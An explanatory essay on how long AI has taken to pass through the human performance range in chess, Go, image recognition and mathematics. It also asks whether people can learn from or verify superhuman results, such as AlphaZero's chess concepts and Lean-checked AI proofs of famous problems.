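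Computers also learned to diagnose diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs. They started just below expert level and took about ten years to reach it, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*.

| Task | Start | End | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner, 1957 | Above the best human, 2006 | About 49 |
| Draughts | Beginner, about 1956 | Above the best human, 1994 | About 38 |
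| Go | Beginner, before 1987 | Above the best human, 2017 | More than 30 |
| StarCraft | Beginner, 1998 | High professional level, about 2019 | About 21 |
| Diabetic retinopathy | Just below an expert | Expert | About 10 |
| Image recognition | Untrained person, 2012 | Trained person, 2015 | 3 |
| The quiz show *Jeopardy!* | Lower champion level | Above the best champion, 2011 | 2 or 3 |

AI's longest passages through the human range were all in games that people have to learn. A mouse can't play chess at all, so almost no level of chess ability lies below the human range, and the first program to play a complete game was already about as good as a human beginner. Recognising objects is different, because many animals do it well. Programs spent more than 14 years below the level of an untrained person, then took three years to get from that level to a trained person's. Yudkowsky's diagram,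 which shows a long approach to a narrow human range, fits image recognition much better than chess.

The human range in these games would also be narrower if we compared only people who had trained equally hard. AI Impacts accepts that general intelligence may therefore behave differently from board games.

### Mathematics since 2025

AI recently made much faster progress in mathematics. In July 2025 two AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. That same month, Epoch released FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of 50 research-level problems, and the best AI solved only about 5 percent of them. By September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 percent on a corrected version of the set, as the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The model then solved the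 last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the test too easy to measure further progress.

The two scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch found errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems and the corrected Tier 4 has 43 problems instead of 50. Where the answer key was wrong, a correct solution would have been marked wrong, so the errors may have lowered the first score. But they are unlikely to explain most of the rise from 5 to 97.6 percent.

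The series shows how fast AI moved through only the top of the human range in these 14 months, on problems with answers that a computer can check. Most people would score zero on Tier 4, and even a leading mathematician might solve few of the problems outside their own field. AI also had to learn school and university mathematics before it could attempt any of them. The series doesn't measure how good AI is at choosing which problems are worth solving.

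### Yudkowsky's concession in 2025

In 2025, after the Olympiad results, an X user wrote that the biggest lesson of recent years was that the chart showing a tiny gap between the village idiot and Einstein was "completely wrong". Yudkowsky agreed that he had underestimated the distance, partly out of "youthful idealism". He added that AI had still covered that distance in less than 7 percent of its 75-year history, or about five years. He thought AI had arguably reached the village idiot's level only with GPT-4o or o1, two OpenAI models from 2024.

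Some readers took this as an admission that the diagram was wrong. Others were puzzled, because they had always understood the diagram to be about how much room there is above Einstein, and nothing since seemed relevant to that. Yudkowsky then clarified that he had been wrong about how long AI would take to get from apparently a village idiot to apparently Einstein, and that he hadn't been talking about the space above Einstein.

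His concession matters because, in his 2008 debate with Hanson, he predicted that AI would at some point become far more capable within weeks or hours, not years or decades. If today's models are the AI he had in mind, progress has been much slower than he predicted. His defenders can answer that he was describing an AI that improves itself, whereas people have done most of the work of improving these models. In that case, his prediction may still come true, but AI's years near human level are no evidence for it.

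### Why models might linger near human level

Language models may have stayed near human level for years because they learn from human writing. Before training, a model produces random text. Within months, it acquires much of what ordinary people know and can do by learning to predict what people wrote. Going further is harder because the internet contains an enormous amount of ordinary writing but very little by people like Einstein. If this explanation is right, the slower progress reflects a shortage of good examples and doesn't show how far apart the village idiot and Einstein are.

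AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself, without using any human games. It started with random moves, and after three days of training it won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. A single training run crossed the human range in days, although researchers had taken decades to find a method that could do this.

Mathematics fits the explanation too. When a computer can check an answer, a model can try many approaches and learn from the ones that work, so it no longer depends on human examples. This could be why AI moved quickly from olympiad problems to research problems. But AI companies also put a lot of effort into mathematics, which might explain the speed equally well.

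Learning from human writing doesn't necessarily limit a model to human ability. Suppose an author multiplies two large primes and writes the product, followed by the two primes. The author only had to multiply, but a model that reliably predicted the primes from the product would have to factor it, which is much harder. Models also haven't obviously stalled since reaching roughly human level. METR's time horizons, for example, have kept growing. Learning from human writing therefore better explains how quickly models reached human level than what has happened since.

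Another possibility is that wide knowledge makes up for weaker reasoning. A language model is trained on far more text than any person has read, and it can often solve a problem because its training data included many similar ones. Yet it needs vastly more examples than a person to learn something new. It might therefore perform like an average professional while its knowledge is far above the human range and its ability to learn is below it. Developers can keep adding knowledge, but each addition may improve performance less than better reasoning would, which would slow AI's progress through the human range.

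This explanation assumes that we can separate intelligence from knowledge. Much of what we call intelligence may be knowledge of how to solve problems. In that case, the model's reasoning differs from a person's more in how it was acquired than in how strong it is. Its need for so many examples might also be temporary. Larger networks generally learn more from each example, and by rough estimates today's language models are still 10 to 100 times smaller than the brain.

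### What the crossing times measure

The time AI takes to cross the human range depends on the method as well as the distance. In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, Greenblatt illustrates how much the method matters by comparing OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on exams that people also take, such as the American law school admission test. GPT-4 scored about one standard deviation higher, with perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute. Later OpenAI models improved by a similar amount in competitive programming and mathematics for each tenfold increase in effective compute. Greenblatt gives higher estimates for other kinds of mind.

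In a profession of two million people, the best person is about five standard deviations above the median. The table shows how much extra effective compute it would take to cover that distance at each of his rates.

| Kind of mind | Standard deviations per tenfold increase | Increase needed from median to best |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | About 1 | 100,000 times |
| AlphaGo Zero | 2 to 4 | About 18 to 320 times |
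| Human brains, judging by brain size and IQ | 2 to 6 | About 7 to 320 times |

If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a language model would take about five years to get from the level of the median professional to that of the best. An AI that improved as quickly as the highest estimate for brains would cover the same distance in about ten months. Greenblatt warns that the error bars are huge, and the figure for brains comes from a correlation that may not show what a larger brain would do. But the differences are large enough to show that crossing time depends on the rate of improvement as well as the distance.

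The time AI takes to cross the human range on a task also doesn't show how far it can go beyond the best human. Go programs took more than 30 years to pass the best human, but Greenblatt thinks the best program anyone could now build would easily beat the best player from a billion Earths. On a task where the best possible performance is just above the best human's, AI could cross the range quickly and still gain only a small lead.

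Nobody can date the beginning or end of AI's passage through the human range of general ability. GPT-5 scored zero for storing new long-term memories on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale, in the same year that other models reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad. Self-driving cars react faster than people and don't get lost, but they have had trouble with unusual conditions such as ice or an animal on the road. A system that is far above people at some things and far below them at others can have an average score inside the human range for years without resembling a person of average ability.

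To compare the human range with the human–ape gap, we would also need to know when AI reached a chimpanzee's level. If AI had progressed steadily, taking 20 years to get from a chimpanzee to the least able human and five more to reach the most able, the gap between chimpanzees and the least able human would be four times as wide as the human range. But it's hard to say when AI reached a chimpanzee's level, because the two have such different abilities. GPT-2, a 2019 model that some people have suggested was roughly as intelligent as a chimpanzee, could write a passable paragraph of English, which no chimpanzee can do, but it couldn't have found its way through a forest or cracked a nut.

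## Whether people can follow what superhuman systems find

Nobody can teach physics to a chimpanzee. If the best programs were already as far above people as people are above chimpanzees, we would expect people to be unable to learn what those programs discover. Programs have found things in chess, Go and mathematics that no person had found, so we can check whether people are able to learn them.

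Someone faced with such a discovery might be able to do one of three things:

- Follow an explanation of it, and perhaps use the idea elsewhere.
- Check that it is correct without following it.
- Neither follow it nor check it.

Chimpanzees can neither follow nor check anything in physics, since they can't even understand the questions.

### Teaching AlphaZero's chess ideas to grandmasters

AlphaZero also taught itself chess and became far stronger than any person. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched its neural network for ideas that human players lacked and tried to teach them to four grandmasters (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, 2025).

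The network turns each chess position into a long list of numbers, *z*. Schut and colleagues compared the lists along the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with the lists along lines it had considered and rejected. They then looked for another list, *v*, that met this condition at every step:

*v* · *z*(preferred line) ≥ *v* · *z*(rejected line)

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. A list *v* that meets the condition corresponds to something the preferred line has more of, such as active pieces. For things AlphaZero avoids, the inequality is reversed. Schut and colleagues favoured lists with few nonzero entries, so that each would represent a single idea.

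Schut and colleagues next trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated each candidate idea. They removed the 97.6 percent of candidates that it couldn't learn. They then dropped 27.1 percent of the remainder because those ideas weren't clearly more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones.

The four grandmasters included Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion, and Dommaraju Gukesh, who won the title in 2024. Each began with 12 to 16 puzzles, four for each idea, and tried to find the move AlphaZero would play. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles based on the same ideas. Nobody named or described the ideas, so the players had to work them out from the examples.

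| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

They improved on eight of the 13 ideas, stayed level on three and got worse on two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then moved the bishop back to the natural square. The pawn's advance weakened the defences around Black's king, so a few moves later White could give up its queen and still have the better position. Players already knew about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, but combining them this way was new. The grandmaster who studied the idea solved none of its four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards.

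An earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), also describes a grandmaster's failure with one idea, which was to value space and active pieces above winning back lost material. The grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one of the first puzzles for this idea but not in a later one.

Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. No comparison group took the second test without seeing the solutions, so the players may have improved partly because they had learned to expect strange moves. The study also used only ideas that a weaker program could learn. Many of the rejected candidates may have been noise, but others could have been ideas too hard to teach this way. Some of AlphaZero's strength also comes from calculating far more than a person can, and people can't be taught to do that.

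People may have been able to learn from AlphaZero because it had partly rediscovered what they already knew. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) reports that many human chess concepts can be found in its network.

### Human Go after AlphaGo

Professional Go players have had years to learn from superhuman programs. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, measured the quality of more than 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021, all from the first 60 moves of a game. They used KataGo, a superhuman program, to choose its own move in each position and to estimate the chance of winning after either move:

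quality = 100 − (chance after KataGo's move − chance after the player's move)

If KataGo's move gives a 52 percent chance of winning and the player's gives 50 percent, the player's move scores 98.

The quality of human Go moves changed little from 1950 until AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016, then rose sharply. Shin and colleagues defined a new move as the first in each game to make its sequence of moves different from every earlier game in their records. These moves improved by about 1.1 points, while other moves improved by about 0.6. New moves had been about 0.6 points worse than other moves before superhuman programs, and were only about 0.1 points worse afterwards.

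Players could have achieved some of this by memorizing what the programs play, but three further results suggest that they also learned something more general:

- About 60 percent of the players' moves differed from KataGo's choice, and the quality of these moves rose too.
- Players also replied better after an opponent had departed from KataGo's choice, when a memorized sequence would no longer help.
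- Moves 21 to 50 improved, although 99 percent of games had become unique by move 21.

The programs probably caused the improvement, since it coincided with their arrival after 66 nearly flat years, though the timing doesn't prove it. KataGo may also favour a style that players copied from similar programs, but it is much stronger than the players, so moves it rates highly are probably good. Professionals still can't beat the best programs on equal terms, so they have learned only part of what makes the programs strong.

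### Checking a proof without following it

In mathematics, people have mostly been able to check that AI's biggest discoveries are true without understanding why. Similarly, someone with a calculator can confirm that 1 + 3, 1 + 3 + 5 and 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 are all square numbers without seeing why the pattern continues. Arranging dots in a square shows why, because the next odd number is always exactly enough to add one more row and one more column.

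Until recently, mathematicians could usually check a proof only by following its reasoning. The programming language Lean lets them check a proof without following it. Once someone has written the proof in Lean, a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the basic axioms. The kernel could have a bug, but programmers have written versions of it in several languages, and the same bug is unlikely to be in all of them, according to the Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. People still have to confirm that the statement at the top of the file matches the problem they wanted to solve.

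On 20 November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean. The next day the two organisations behind Lean and its main mathematics library certified both the statement and the proof, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). But nobody has verified it the traditional way, by reading it, and the Oxford mathematician James Maynard noted that no human fully understands it yet.

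That includes Alpöge. The Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that he chose the approach but Claude then "far outpaced" him. He warned that his summary of Claude's part might make no sense. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it outrageous to release a proof that its author didn't fully understand. Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago defended Alpöge and said work on the hypothesis could now begin.

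In September 2026, OpenAI released a 166-page proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), Maynard says it has been very difficult to get any human understanding from it. Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge later found that the Lean code, the version checked by computer, doesn't match the written paper, according to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code does contain a correct solution. If so, readers of the paper have been studying a different argument from the one the computer checked.

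In October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe subatomic forces, has a sound mathematical basis. This is the first half of another famous problem. On 10 November a committee of five physicists said it was satisfied, after checking that about a million lines of Lean code stated the right problem. The physicists also said they "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*.

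### The October manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 math manuscripts in 372 groups of related results, all from an unreleased model. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Nearly every result came from one AI agent answering a single prompt, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*.

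Mathematicians have confirmed only some of this work. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. About 42 percent of the main results have a Lean proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). People have to check the rest by reading the arguments. An independent group of mathematicians advised OpenAI on the release but did not endorse the findings, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

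If one mathematician needed a month to understand each of the 372 groups of results, understanding them all would take 31 years.

At least one AI result seems to have become part of ordinary mathematics. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a set can be the same distance apart. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that the disproof had inspired further work by August. If the company's account is right, people are learning from the result.

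### Long proofs and deep ones

A proof can be impossible to read because it is long. In 2016 three computer scientists proved that nobody can colour all the whole numbers red or blue without making some Pythagorean triple, such as 3, 4 and 5, all one colour. Their computer-generated proof filled 200 terabytes. No one could read it in a lifetime, but the program that produced it used no deep ideas and only worked through an enormous number of cases.

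The Riemann proof is also longer than it needs to be. Alpöge admits that the code is "full of garbage" and expects most of the argument to turn out to be unnecessary. One team has already cut it to about 76,000 lines, according to Datta (2026), in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*. At a thousand lines a day, the original would take more than 46 years to read, and the short version would take two and a half months. But shorter code isn't necessarily easier to understand. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects that extracting the ideas will take years, according to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*.

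The Yang–Mills proof may also have needed more work than people had been willing to do, rather than a deeper kind of thought. It builds on methods that the mathematician Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, told Mint that ten mathematicians like Balaban would have finished the proof by the 1990s.

These proofs don't yet put people in the position of chimpanzees, because mathematicians can state the problems, explain why they matter and recognise many of the methods. If people still don't understand a proof after a few months, that doesn't show it is permanently closed to human minds in Colin McGinn's sense.

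| Discovery | What people can do with it so far |
|---|---|
| AlphaZero's selected chess ideas | Follow some of them and use them in new positions |
| Superhuman Go play | Follow part of it and find better moves of their own |
| Disproof of Erdős's conjecture | Probably follow it, since others have built on it |
| Navier–Stokes, Yang–Mills and Riemann proofs | Check them by computer, but not fully follow them |
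| October manuscripts with Lean proofs | Check them, and perhaps follow some |
| October manuscripts without Lean proofs | Neither, until somebody works through them |

### Narrow abilities and human foundations

None of these systems comes near the standard that Genewein and colleagues set for superintelligence. AlphaZero plays only board games. The mathematical models can do much more, but Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* suggests that a model might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

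The mathematical models also learned from human writing, and their proofs use human concepts. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio said that the Riemann proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, Torres reports. The Navier–Stokes result may draw on human work more directly. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University accuse OpenAI of taking their unpublished work, according to The Week's *Proof* (2026). A machine that had developed its own concepts might be much harder to learn from. AlphaZero learned without human examples, but chess has only six kinds of piece and a few pages of rules. We don't yet have a machine that is superhuman across many fields and reached its ideas independently of people.

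We are also more likely to hear about discoveries that somebody can check. Medicine has nothing like Lean, so doctors who couldn't follow a machine's reasoning about a new drug would have to run a trial. If a machine recommended a policy whose benefits would take fifty years to appear, people might be unable to follow its reasoning or test the advice in time. A superintelligence's best ideas could be like this, and we might mistake them for errors.
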